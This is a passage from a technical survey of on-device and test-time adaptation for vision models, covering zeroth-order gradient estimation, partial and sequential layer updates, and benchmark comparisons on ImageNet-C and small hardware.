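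FOA does not need to calculate how a prompt affects the loss inside the network, so it also works on quantised models, but it is slow. In Ma and colleagues' server test, FOA with 27 passes scored 66.1% and used only 870 megabytes, but took 3.33 seconds per batch, over ten times as long as PEA. Even with nine passes, it took 98.9 seconds per batch on the Jetson.

Prompts also limit what FOA can change. Sójka and colleagues found that training normalisation parameters with true labels gave much better accuracy than training prompts with them. Searching the normalisation parameters directly is impractical because the search stores a covariance matrix. For the 24,576 parameters they adapt in ViT-Base, the matrix would take about 2.4 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry.

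Their method, PACE, searches over 2,304 numbers instead, which reduces the matrix to about 21 megabytes. A fixed random projection turns those numbers into changes to all 24,576 parameters. This works if useful updates lie close to a small subspace, and in their analysis 566 directions explained 90% of the variation in the gradients across ImageNet-C. Choosing the subspace from those gradients did worse than choosing it at random (64.8% compared with 67.0%), apparently because the loss then changed much faster in some directions than in others.

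PACE also stops searching when the centre of its distribution moves by less than 4.5% between batches. It resumes when the features of the first layer shift, starting from the best of up to 30 stored solutions. On ImageNet-C with ViT-Base, it adapted on about half the batches and took 5.4 hours on a desktop graphics card, compared with 11.6 hours for FOA. PACE scored 67.0% using 863 megabytes of memory, and FOA scored 65.0% using 832 megabytes.

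Even so, 5.4 hours is long compared with Tent, which Zhang and colleagues timed at 123 seconds for one corruption on the same model of card, or about half an hour for all 15. PACE suits a device that stays in stable conditions. Once it had stopped searching, PACE processed 13 images per second on a Jetson Xavier NX, while FOA processed 0.45.

### Estimating the gradient from two passes

Zeroth-order optimisation estimates a gradient from changes in the loss. The device picks a random direction u, moves the parameters θ a small distance c along it and then the same distance the other way, and computes

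estimate = [L(θ + cu) − L(θ − cu)] / (2c) × u.

For the loss a² + b² at the point (1, 0), the true gradient is (2, 0). Moving forward and backward by c times the direction (1, 1) gives losses of (1 + c)² + c² and (1 − c)² + c². Their difference is 4c, and dividing it by 2c gives 2, so the gradient estimate is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The same calculation along (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The two estimates average to the true gradient, but a step using either one alone would also change b, which is already at its best value.

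This error grows with the number of parameters. Each measurement gives only the slope along u, and the estimate assigns that slope to every parameter, including those that did not contribute to the change in loss. If the d entries of u are each 1 or −1, the estimate's squared length is on average d times that of the true gradient. In the example, d is 2, and the squared length is 8 for the estimate and 4 for the true gradient.

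ViT-Base has about 38,000 normalisation parameters, so a gradient estimate from one direction is typically about 195 times as long as the true gradient and almost perpendicular to it. Averaging estimates from five directions only reduces this ratio to about 87. The device must therefore take very small steps or use many more forward passes.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that plain zeroth-order estimates for these parameters had almost no alignment with the true gradient. Their method, ZOTTA, updates only three of the twelve blocks, or about 9,200 parameters. It picks blocks whose features still separate source images from shifted ones. Its loss combines entropy with the distance from stored source statistics, because such statistics change more smoothly than predictions do. Updating the three blocks gave 66.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 63.7% for updating all twelve.

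Wang and Wang (2026), in *FOZO*, argue that the difficulty is less than the number of parameters implies. They assume that, near the current parameters, the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. Random movement along the others then does little harm, and convergence depends on the number of strongly curved directions. FOZO applies zeroth-order estimates to prompts, averages several estimates and shrinks c as adaptation proceeds. It scored 59.5% on a 5,000-image version of ImageNet-C, compared with 58.1% for FOA. In Cha and colleagues' comparison, which gave each method only two passes on an 8-bit model, FOZO and FOA scored about the same (57.7% and 57.9%).

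The table shows the resources ZOTTA uses to reach its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran ViT-Base on ImageNet-C in batches of 64 and measured the time taken to process 50,000 images on a desktop graphics card. DeYO is an entropy method that also discards images whose prediction barely changes when their patches are shuffled.

| Method | Accuracy | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5% | 819 MB | 54 s |
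| ZOTTA, 2 passes | 61.7% | 824 MB | 114 s |
| ZOTTA, 4 passes | 64.9% | 824 MB | 230 s |
| ZOTTA, 10 passes | 66.6% | 825 MB | 559 s |
| FOA, 28 passes | 66.3% | 832 MB | 1,648 s |
| SAR | 62.7% | 5,166 MB | 243 s |
| EATA | 66.5% | 5,175 MB | 128 s |
| EATA with checkpointing | 66.5% | 2,701 MB | 226 s |
| DeYO | 68.2% | 5,351 MB | 180 s |

With ten passes, ZOTTA used 84% less memory than SAR and scored 3.9 percentage points higher, but took more than twice as long. The four-pass version is stronger evidence for the method because it scored 2.2 points higher than SAR in slightly less time. EATA matched the ten-pass version's score in under a quarter of the time, which makes it an alternative on devices with enough memory. If images arrive as fast as the unadapted model can process them, a method that makes ten passes per batch would have to skip about nine batches in ten.

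ZOTTA's lead over SAR comes from the source statistics in its loss, not from a better way of following the gradient. With entropy as its only loss, ZOTTA scored 60.6%, below SAR. The statistics need only 64 source images, but SAR does not use them. A backward pass could also lower the combined loss.

### Combining models from other devices

Another way to reduce the number of parameters is to search over mixtures of existing models. In Mitsuzumi and colleagues' system, devices with plenty of memory adapt by backpropagation and send their models to a server. A small device receives the original model and the differences between it and the adapted ones. Its own parameters become

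original + w₁ × difference 1 + w₂ × difference 2 + …,

with separate weights for each group of parameters. The device adjusts only these weights, using zeroth-order estimates. It stores the random seed for each direction instead of the direction itself and regenerates the numbers when it needs them. The server first removes small differences and merges similar ones, which leaves fewer weights to adjust.

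On ImageNet-C, the method lowered a vision transformer's error from 60.2% to 54.3%, although the pool never included a model adapted to the corruption being tested. Most of this gain came from merging the other devices' trimmed models, which gave 55.1% without any search. Searching on the device lowered the error by only another 0.8 points. Mitsuzumi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still less accurate than backpropagation, and each update takes two extra forward passes.

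### Searching after the encoder

FOA and ZOTTA are slow because each candidate has to pass through most of the network. ELaTTA, from *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), runs the image through the network once, stores the features that reach the classifier and searches for a correction to them. The developer finds the 16 directions in which source features vary most, and ELaTTA searches for one number per direction. It tries 12 candidates in each of eight rounds, passing each through only the classifier, and keeps the one with the lowest prediction entropy.

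On a Raspberry Pi 5, ELaTTA raised ViT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.0% to 57.9% by adapting to each image separately. This took slightly more time per image (754 milliseconds, up from 663) and slightly more peak memory (1,109 megabytes, up from 1,081). NEO's simpler correction improved accuracy slightly more after one batch of 64 images, but ELaTTA needs no earlier images.

ELaTTA can't recover information the network lost before the classifier, or correct features outside its 16 directions. With batches of 64 and corruptions applied one after another, it scored 59.5%, compared with 61.6% for FOA and 63.2% for CAZO, a zeroth-order method that changes small adapters inside the network.

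### Predictive coding

Predictive coding, which began as a model of the brain, replaces the backward pass with a rule that uses only information from neighbouring layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the next. For an input x, one hidden value h and a target output t, the total prediction error is

E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(t − w₂h)².

The device first keeps the weights fixed and adjusts h until E stops falling. It then changes each weight in proportion to the error at its output multiplied by the value at its input.

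Suppose x, w₁ and w₂ are all 1 and the target is 2. An ordinary forward pass gives h = 1 and an output of 1. The method then adjusts h to 1.5, which splits the output error of 1 into two errors of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and w₂ by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.075. Backpropagation would also raise both weights, but by 0.1 each.

Local updates could suit a chip that keeps each layer's weights and activity close together, because layers can update in parallel. The memory saving is less certain, because the device must hold every layer's activity and error while they settle. Settling also takes repeated calculations. On a deployed model, t would have to come from a pseudo-label or a self-supervised task. Zhang et al., Sójka et al. and Cha et al. all left predictive coding out of their comparisons, so their results don't show whether it could compete with FOA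 or QuAR.

### Accuracy compared with backpropagation

Whether these methods match backpropagation depends on the model, the shift and which backpropagation method they are compared with. The table gives the most accurate method of each kind in several comparisons. Batches contain 64 images unless otherwise noted. CoTTA trains on the predictions of a slowly changing copy of the model.

| Test | Without backpropagation | With backpropagation | Source |
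|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | ZOTTA, 66.6% | DeYO, 68.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-C, corruptions in sequence | ZOTTA, 65.0% | EATA, 66.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same | PACE, 67.0% | Tent, 61.7% | Sójka and colleagues |
| The same | PEA with altered copies, 66.5% | CMF, 65.9% | Ma and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, corruptions in sequence | PEA with altered copies, 44.8% | CMF, 43.7% | Ma and colleagues |
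| ResNet-50 with group normalisation, one corruption at a time | ZOTTA, 44.9% | EATA, 47.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100-C | ZOTTA, 68.9% | DeYO, 75.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ViT-Base, photographs to clip art, paintings and sketches | PACE, 57.0% | CoTTA, 62.0% | Sójka and colleagues |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-C, single images | ZOTTA, 67.4% | DeYO, 67.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
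| ViT-Base, ImageNet-C, single images, reset after each | ELaTTA, 57.8% | SURGEON, 56.9% | Luo and colleagues |
| 6-bit ViT-Base, ImageNet-C | QuAR, 54.4% | SPA, 59.1% | Cha and colleagues |

On ImageNet-C, the best methods with and without backpropagation score within about two points of each other on full-precision models. The exception is PACE, which leads by 5.3 points, but Sójka and colleagues compared it only with Tent, SAR and CoTTA. EATA scored almost as high as PACE in Zhang and colleagues' version of the same test, so PACE's lead is probably due to weaker baselines.

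Methods that use backpropagation are more clearly ahead when image style changes. On three further test sets of artistic renditions, sketches and difficult natural photographs, ZOTTA averaged 53.3% with ViT-Base, compared with 55.3% for Tent and 57.5% for DeYO. On CIFAR-100-C, ZOTTA was more than five points behind both EATA and DeYO with ViT-Base and matched EATA only with the ResNet-50, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to both methods.

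Results with small batches depend on whether a method can use earlier images. When Luo and colleagues reset FOA after every image, it scored 54.4%, slightly below the unadapted model, because one image gives poor feature statistics. It scored 64.6% in Zhang and colleagues' single-image test. In that test, ZOTTA kept a queue of four earlier images, a strategy taken from FOA, and such a queue probably explains most of FOA's improvement too.

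To run backpropagation methods on the 6-bit model, Cha and colleagues had to supply an approximate gradient, which the deployed integer software does not provide. SPA was then almost five points more accurate than QuAR, but it needed 23 gigabytes of memory and took five times as long. Tent, SAR and EATA used about 9 gigabytes each and were less accurate than QuAR. All four backpropagation methods ran out of memory on a Jetson Orin Nano, so the practical alternative to QuAR there was another method without backpropagation.

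The approach also works on larger models that read both text and images. Zhang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on questions from MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. ZOTTA raised accuracy from 34.7% to 38.9%, while FOA reached 36.1% and Tent reached 39.6%.

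## Choosing which part of the model to update

Most of the methods so far change only part of the model, such as γ and β in Tent. Such a partial update minimises the same loss as a full update, but searches only over a subset S of the parameters:

minimise L(θ_S, θ_rest) over θ_S, with θ_rest frozen.

With θ_rest frozen, the loss on the adaptation data can't go below the best a full update could reach. For example, changing the classifier can't recover a detail that an early layer has discarded. But a smaller set of parameters is also less able to fit the peculiarities of a few images or the mistakes in a set of pseudo-labels, so a partial update can be more accurate on new data than a full one. Freezing also saves memory and time, by an amount that depends on where the updated layers are as well as how many parameters they hold.

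### Surgical fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune only part of a network usually pick the last layers, on the assumption that early features suit most images. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this by updating one contiguous group of layers at a time and freezing the rest. They used small labelled target sets, such as 1,000 images for CIFAR-10-C, and three kinds of shift:

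- **Input-level shifts** change the pixels, as in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.
- **Feature-level shifts** keep the classes but change their members. In Entity-30, the class "vegetables" contains different vegetables in the source and the target.
- **Output-level shifts** change how features relate to labels. In CIFAR-Flip, label y becomes 9 − y. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender in the source but not in the target.

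Updating the first block worked best for input-level shifts, a middle block for feature-level shifts, and the last layer for output-level shifts. CIFAR-Flip, which Lee and colleagues also call a label shift, is a concept shift in the sense used earlier, so no label-free method could correct it.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | No adaptation | Full update | Best single block or layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
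| CIFAR-10-C | Input | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | Feature | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Output | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Updating only the best block beat a full update by 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found the best block by adapting each block separately and comparing the results on held-out target labels. On CIFAR-10-C, updating the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over a full update shrank as the labelled set grew.

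Updating only part of a vision transformer also worked better than updating all of it on two datasets with natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains medical images whose lighting and processing vary by hospital. Updating only the embedding layer, the first in the network, raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for a full update. On FMoW, a set of satellite images from different regions, updating only the last three blocks raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for a full update.

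Some of this advantage depended on the optimiser. The figures above come from plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, updating the embedding layer led by only half a point on Camelyon17 (96.9% to 96.4%). On FMoW, updating all of the same transformer lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, while updating the last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. A larger transformer did slightly better with a full update (52.9%) than with an update to any subset.

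In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues added noise to the parameters of one part of a ResNet-26 and then retrained different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining the last layer. But neighbouring layers can sometimes compensate. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining the third block gave 92.0%, about the same as retraining the last layer.

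### Why the right layer depends on the shift

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a two-layer network,

f(x) = v · ReLU(Bx),

where B is the first layer and v the last. Suppose a shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A but leaves the labels alone. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the shift exactly. Changing v may not help at all. For example, take a network with two positive inputs and one feature, which copies x₁, the correct output. If the shift swaps the inputs, the feature contains x₂ instead, and no value of v can recover x₁.

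Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv corrects this. If t is −1 and all the entries of v are positive, changing B alone can't correct it, because ReLU features are never negative and so the model can't produce negative outputs.

A full update could make either correction, so these cases don't explain why a full update sometimes does worse. Lee and colleagues explain this using a linear network and a small target set. Suppose the network's output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃) and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. In the source data, x₃ is always 0, so training might end with v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). In the target data, x₃ is sometimes nonzero, and the only labelled examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

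Updating b alone gives b = (1, 1, 1), which is correct for every input. A full update also changes v. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − (b₁² + b₂² + b₃²) constant, here at −1, and leaves b₂ at 1 because neither example involves x₂. It ends with v at about 1.19 and both b₁ and b₃ at about 0.84. The network then gets both training examples right, but its output for (0, 1, 0) has risen to 1.19 from the correct value of 1 that it learned from the source.

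Lee and colleagues prove that this kind of loss occurs with high probability when the target examples cover all the new directions but too few of the old ones. If the examples covered every direction, a full update that fitted them perfectly would also be correct everywhere.

### Freezing layers without labels

All the updates above used labels. Lee and colleagues also tested MEMO, a method that needs no labels. It makes altered copies of one image, averages the model's predictions for them, and updates the model to lower the entropy of that average. They either reset the model after each image or kept the updates.

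| Updated part | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Everything | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

When the model was reset after each image, the full update was the most accurate on both datasets. Freezing the later layers helped only when updates accumulated, so here it mainly protected against a build-up of bad updates. Updating only the last layer had almost no effect, with or without the reset.

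The collapse to 1.8% may overstate the danger of full updates, because Lee and colleagues took their ImageNet-C settings from the version of MEMO that resets and did not tune them for accumulated updates. They did tune the settings on CIFAR-10-C, but used 1,000 labelled test images that a deployed device would not have. Freezing the other layers also did not prevent losses on every corruption. When updates accumulated in the first layer alone, accuracy on ImageNet-C's fog corruption fell from 55.2% to 46.5%.

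### Useful layers are often expensive

For corrupted images, the most useful layers to update are at the start of the network, where an update needs the longest backward pass. In *Towards Low-Energy Adaptive Personalization for Resource-Constrained Devices*, Huang, Millar and colleagues (2024) measured the energy this takes on a Raspberry Pi 4. With 32-by-32 images, updating only the first block of a ResNet-26 used 15% less energy than a full update, while updating only the last layer used 68% less. With 128-by-128 images, the savings were 16% and 70%. In *AdaShadow*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that updating a network's first layer took about as long as updating its last four.

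Yang, Chiang and colleagues, in *Cache and Reuse*, argue for updating only the last layers because it takes less computation. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on a collection of labelled image tasks. Training the last four blocks took about 500 million arithmetic operations and gave 68.3% accuracy. Training the whole network took 1,258 million operations and raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

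Once the early layers are frozen, most of the remaining work is running images through them. When Yang and colleagues trained only the last five blocks, the frozen part accounted for 53% of the arithmetic and 79% of the memory traffic. They stored its outputs and reused them in later passes over the data, which made training MobileNetV2's last block 6.6 times as fast on a Jetson Orin NX. For training the last five blocks on CIFAR-100, the stored outputs took up 3.6 gigabytes, or 226 megabytes after compression to 2 bits per number. This works only if the device trains repeatedly on the same images, so it doesn't help with a live stream that supplies each image once. Updating the first layer would also make all the stored outputs out of date.

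Yang and colleagues' results are compatible with those on surgical fine-tuning because the two papers study different changes. Yang and colleagues moved ImageNet models to new sets of classes, such as flowers and car models, which always require a new classifier. The surgical fine-tuning paper includes shifts such as fog, which changes a photograph's features but not its label.

### Choosing layers with labels

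Trying each block separately takes too long on most devices. Lee and colleagues instead scaled the learning rate of each group of weights or offsets in proportion to the size of its gradient divided by the size of its parameters. This method needed only one run and matched or beat a full update on all seven datasets. On most of them it did worse than updating only the best block. On CIFAR-Flip, for example, it scored 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for the best block. The method saves no memory in the backward pass, because the device has to compute every gradient before it can compare them.

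Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, choose the layers on a server before deployment. Their contribution analysis works as follows:

1. Measure how much accuracy improves when training updates the offsets of the last k layers as well as the classifier, for each k.
2. Measure the further gain from also updating the weights of one layer, or an eighth, a quarter or half of its channels.
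3. Search for the combination with the largest total gain that fits in the available memory.

MCUNet has 43 convolutional layers, which gives about 10³⁰ ways to choose what to update, so Lin and colleagues use an evolutionary search. They predict the gain from each combination by adding up the gains from separate layers. This sum is only an approximation, but combinations with a higher predicted total tended to score higher in training.

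With 100 kilobytes of extra memory, the search selected a scheme that froze the early layers completely, updated the offsets of the last 22 layers, and updated some or all of the weights in six layers. Four of those six were in the middle of the network, where updates need the least memory, because early layers have large activations to save and late layers have many weights to copy and update. Updating all of the last few layers took 4.5 to 7.5 times as much extra memory as these sparse updates to reach the same accuracy.

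Lin and colleagues also had to make training work with 8-bit weights. A quantised model represents a weight W as s × W̄, where W̄ is an integer and s is a small scale. If s is 0.01, W̄ is 100 times as large as W, but its gradient is a hundredth of the gradient for W, so the update is 10,000 times too small relative to the weight. Multiplying the gradient by 1/s² corrects this. When they updated the last two blocks of MCUNet, the correction raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 64.9% to 73.5%, about the same as training with 32-bit numbers (73.3%).

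On a microcontroller, the sparse updates reduced peak memory seven- to ninefold compared with a full update. Applying each gradient as soon as it was ready, instead of storing them all, brought the total reduction to about twentyfold. Training on Visual Wake Words, a standard test for very small devices, used 206 kilobytes of memory and reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the same network trained on a server.

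The choice is fixed at deployment, however, and may not suit the data that a particular user collects. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TinyTrain*, let the device choose for each new task, using a few labelled examples. For each channel, one backward pass gives the activations a and their gradients g. Summing a × g over the channel estimates how much the loss would change if the channel were set to zero. The channel's Fisher score is half the average square of this sum over the examples. TinyTrain adds up the channel scores in each layer to get P and ranks the layers by

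P / (relative number of parameters × relative amount of arithmetic),

where "relative" means as a share of the largest value in any layer. It adds layers in order of rank until it reaches the limits on memory and arithmetic, then updates the highest-scoring channels in each. Choosing took 20 to 35 seconds on the devices tested, under 4% of total training time.

The table shows average accuracy for MCUNet on nine image datasets, with the cost of a backward pass.

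| Update | Accuracy | Memory | Batch size | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | | | |
| Full | 66.9% | 906 MB | 100 | 44.9 million |
| Last layer | 54.6% | 2.03 MB | 1 | 1.57 million |
| TinyTL | 66.1% | 542 MB | 100 | 26.4 million |
| Lin and colleagues' sparse update | 64.3% | 1.43 MB | 1 | 11.9 million |
| TinyTrain | 69.3% | 0.89 MB | 1 | 6.51 million |

Most of the thousandfold difference in memory between TinyTrain and a full update comes from their different batch sizes. The full update used about 9 megabytes per image, roughly ten times as much as TinyTrain. Kwon and colleagues used larger batches for full updates and TinyTL because the accuracy of both methods fell sharply with small ones.

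Part of TinyTrain's lead in accuracy over the other partial updates comes from preparation before deployment, when Kwon and colleagues trained its network on many simulated tasks with only a few examples each. When they gave the other methods the same preparation, TinyTL and the sparse update also reached about 69% accuracy on MCUNet, while the full update stayed at about 67%. TinyTrain's main advantages are therefore that it needs fewer resources and no separate search on a server for each task. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2, it finished training in ten minutes, compared with about two hours for a full update.

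### Choosing layers without labels

Test-time adaptation has no labels from which to compute these gains or scores. Fang and colleagues designed AdaShadow to adapt models without labels and under tight deadlines. For example, a car camera recording 60 frames a second leaves about 17 milliseconds per frame. AdaShadow runs the model forward, updates some of its layers, and then runs it forward again on the same images, so every update delays the prediction.

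One method chooses which layers to update by comparing the distribution of each layer's outputs on the new images with an average from earlier conditions. It measures a layer's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. A scheduler then looks for the set of layers with the greatest total importance that can be updated in time. It predicts the update time from the device's current state, such as processor speed and competing programs, because estimates made in advance become wrong when a user opens another app.

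AdaShadow scored the layers of a ResNet-50 on a Raspberry Pi in 0.11 seconds, using less than 9 kilobytes of memory. ElasticTrainer, an earlier method that scores layers by their gradients, took 2.98 seconds and used 2,108 megabytes. Fang and colleagues report that AdaShadow as a whole adapted 2 to 3.5 times as fast as leading test-time methods, with comparable accuracy.

A layer can have a large divergence without needing an update. If fog changes the output of the first layer, it will usually change the outputs of later layers too, even if their parameters are still suitable. AdaShadow's score shows where features have shifted, but a gradient is more direct evidence of where an update would lower the loss.

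GALA, from *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024), uses gradients to choose which layers to update for each input. It measures the angle between a layer's proposed update and its previous updates, and favours layers whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. For example, if the previous updates point along (1, 0), a new update of (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 with them and points in mostly the same direction, while an update of (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.6 and would partly undo them. GALA periodically restarts the comparison so that old updates eventually stop affecting the choice.

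Across several networks, datasets and losses, GALA outperformed both updating every layer and using Lee and colleagues' gradient-based rules. But a layer's updates can be consistent and still wrong, as when Tent keeps raising the probability of the wrong label, "frog". The device also needs the gradient of every candidate layer before it can choose which to update, so GALA improves accuracy more than it saves memory.

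### When the loss is at fault

Updating well-chosen parameters doesn't help if the loss moves them in the wrong direction. Corti, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation*, separated the effect of the loss from the choice of parameters. They adapted the same parameters once without labels and once with them, using the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps.

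They studied models compressed in five ways, since developers often shrink a model to fit a small device. Four of the methods prune channels, each with a different rule for choosing which to remove. The fifth, folding, merges similar channels. All five removed the same fraction of channels in every layer, which cut up to 94.9% of a ResNet-18's parameters and up to 45.8% of a vision transformer's.

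Corti and colleagues then adapted the models to all 15 corruptions at the highest severity. They used SAR for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and SPA for the transformer on ImageNet-C. SPA trains the model so that its prediction for an altered image matches its prediction for the original. In the labelled versions, they replaced the SAR and SPA losses with the ordinary classification loss.

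Supervised updates kept accuracy high at compression levels where label-free updates lost much of their accuracy. The gap widened as compression increased, especially on ImageNet-C. This trend remained after subtracting the gap that existed before compression.

To find the cause, Corti and colleagues computed the cosine between the label-free gradient and the supervised gradient before adaptation. As with the rotation task, a positive value means that the two losses agree. The results differed between settings:

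- For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, the cosine was positive at first. It became negative after pruning had removed 45% to 65% of the parameters, or about 75% with folding.
- On ImageNet-C, it was already negative when pruning or folding had removed only 1% of the channels, and the label-free gradient was larger than the supervised one.
- For the transformer, it stayed weakly positive throughout with the three pruning methods that use data to choose channels. With magnitude pruning, which looks only at the size of the weights, it was sometimes negative.

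As in the two-class case, the entropy gradient is zero when all classes are equally likely, and otherwise reinforces the most probable class, whether or not it is correct. On CIFAR-10-C, heavy compression made predictions nearly uniform, which left little entropy gradient to follow. The supervised gradient does not vanish for uniform predictions. It equals −1/p times the gradient of p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so with ten equally likely classes the multiplier is −10. On ImageNet-C, the main problem was confident mistakes, which produced large gradients in the wrong direction.

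SAR's filter discards uncertain predictions but keeps confident mistakes. When Corti and colleagues used the true labels to remove those mistakes too, the cosine rose to about 0.9 in every setting. This is strong evidence that wrong predictions, more than the choice of parameters, turned the gradient in the wrong direction. A deployed device can't filter this way because it doesn't have the labels. The cosine describes only the start of adaptation and is averaged over all the images, so a negative value doesn't mean the whole run will fail.

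Compression also limits what updating the parameters can achieve. Updating normalisation layers cannot restore channels that pruning has removed, and at high compression the supervised updates also collapsed. Dense models of the same size, trained from scratch, still benefited from adaptation, so the compression itself caused the damage rather than the smaller number of parameters. The gains from PEA and FOA, which avoid the backward pass, also shrank towards zero as compression increased.

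A developer who plans to adapt a compressed model should test how well models adapt after each candidate compression method before choosing one. Models pruned with Wanda or Taylor, two methods that use data, recovered better than models pruned by magnitude. Of the two methods that need no data, folding was better.

### When a partial update is enough

The amount of reliable data matters as much as the kind of shift. In *On-Device Domain Learning for Keyword Spotting on Low-Power Extreme Edge Embedded Systems*, Cioflan, Cavigelli and colleagues (2024) adapted a small spoken-command recognition network to the background noise of a meeting. The device records the new noise and mixes it with labelled words stored in advance, so the user doesn't have to label anything.

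Updating only the classifier changed 780 parameters and needed less than 10 kilobytes of working memory. With 100 stored words and 21 passes over them, it raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points and took 14 seconds and 806 millijoules on a GAP9 microcontroller. Updating the whole network was only 1.2 points better than updating the classifier with 10% of the training words, but 6 points better with all of them. The full set takes 1.1 gigabytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for 100 words, so a device that can store only a small sample loses little accuracy by freezing most of the network. Cioflan and colleagues always included the classifier in the update, so they didn't test whether updating the first layer alone would have handled noise better.

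Object detection is a harder test of adaptation. In *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update in Continually Changing Test Domains?*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2023) froze a detector's original parameters and added a small adaptor beside each block. Each adaptor reduces the number of channels by a factor of 32, applies ReLU and expands the result again. Like LoRA, it initially has no effect on the output. The adaptors are trained to match the means of target features to stored source means, for the whole image and for each object class.

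On driving scenes with changing weather and light, Yoo and colleagues found that updating only the adaptors gave higher accuracy than updating all the parameters or only the normalisation layers. It also used about 60% of the memory of a full update. On a series of 15 corruptions of everyday photographs, the adaptors raised the mean average precision of a transformer-based detector from 17.7 to 22.6. When the detector returned to clean photographs, it scored 42.3, close to its original 43.0. Adaptation slowed the detector from 21.5 to 9.5 frames a second, because the backward pass still had to reach adaptors throughout the network.

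Yoo and colleagues varied the size of the adaptors from 15.7% of the detector's parameters to 0.29%, and the score on the corrupted photographs stayed at 22.6. More parameters would not have helped here, which suggests that the label-free loss or the small batch size limited the score.

When labels are reliable, the number of trainable parameters matters more, and MemFLoRA's adapters recovered most but not all of the gain from full fine-tuning. Low-rank updates are therefore a sensible default when the training signal is weak, examples are few, or the model must keep its earlier abilities. A full update is more likely to be worthwhile when a device has many correct labels and enough memory to train on them.

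When only part of a model is updated, the frozen layers must still produce useful features. In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, an accelerator ran the frozen layers with 8-bit numbers while a Raspberry Pi 5 trained the classifier. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this made training about 15 times as fast as on the Pi alone and left accuracy at 64.6%. For FastViT, which is more sensitive to quantisation, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 50.2% because the classifier could not make up for the damaged features. Developers can check for this problem before deployment by training the chosen parameters on labelled data with a similar shift. If accuracy is still low, a better label-free loss won't fix it, and they need to update different layers or restore the frozen ones.

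## Updating parts of the model one after another

Sometimes updating any single block isn't enough to correct a shift, but the device lacks the memory to update all the blocks together. It can then make sequential partial updates, changing one block at a time while the others stay frozen. Over the whole sequence, every parameter can change, as in a full update.

### Why taking turns lowers peak memory

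The device needs gradients and optimiser state only for the block it is currently updating, and it can reuse that memory for the next block. It also stores fewer activations, because backpropagation through a frozen convolution doesn't require the convolution's input.

In the earlier chain of ten convolutions, a full update saves 514 megabytes of inputs. If the device updates two layers at a time, it saves only two inputs, or 103 megabytes. The gradient may still have to pass through later layers. If a ReLU follows each convolution, the one-bit masks saved for this backward pass add at most 16 megabytes, so the saved activations peak at about 119 megabytes. Frozen layers that recompute their normalisation statistics would increase this total.

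A developer can train the active block on the final loss, computed at the model's output, or on a local loss, computed by a small classifier attached to the block. With a local loss, the backward pass stays within the block. The device can also update each block once or cycle through the blocks repeatedly.

### The error that a single pass leaves

Suppose a model has two blocks with one parameter each, a and b, and its final loss is

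u² + v² + 1.8uv, where u = a − 1 and v = b − 1.

The loss is 0 when a and b are both 1. The table shows what happens if the device starts from a = b = 0 and alternately sets each parameter to its best value while freezing the other.

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Update a | 1.9 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Update b | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.154 |
| Update a again | 1.729 | 0.19 | 0.125 |

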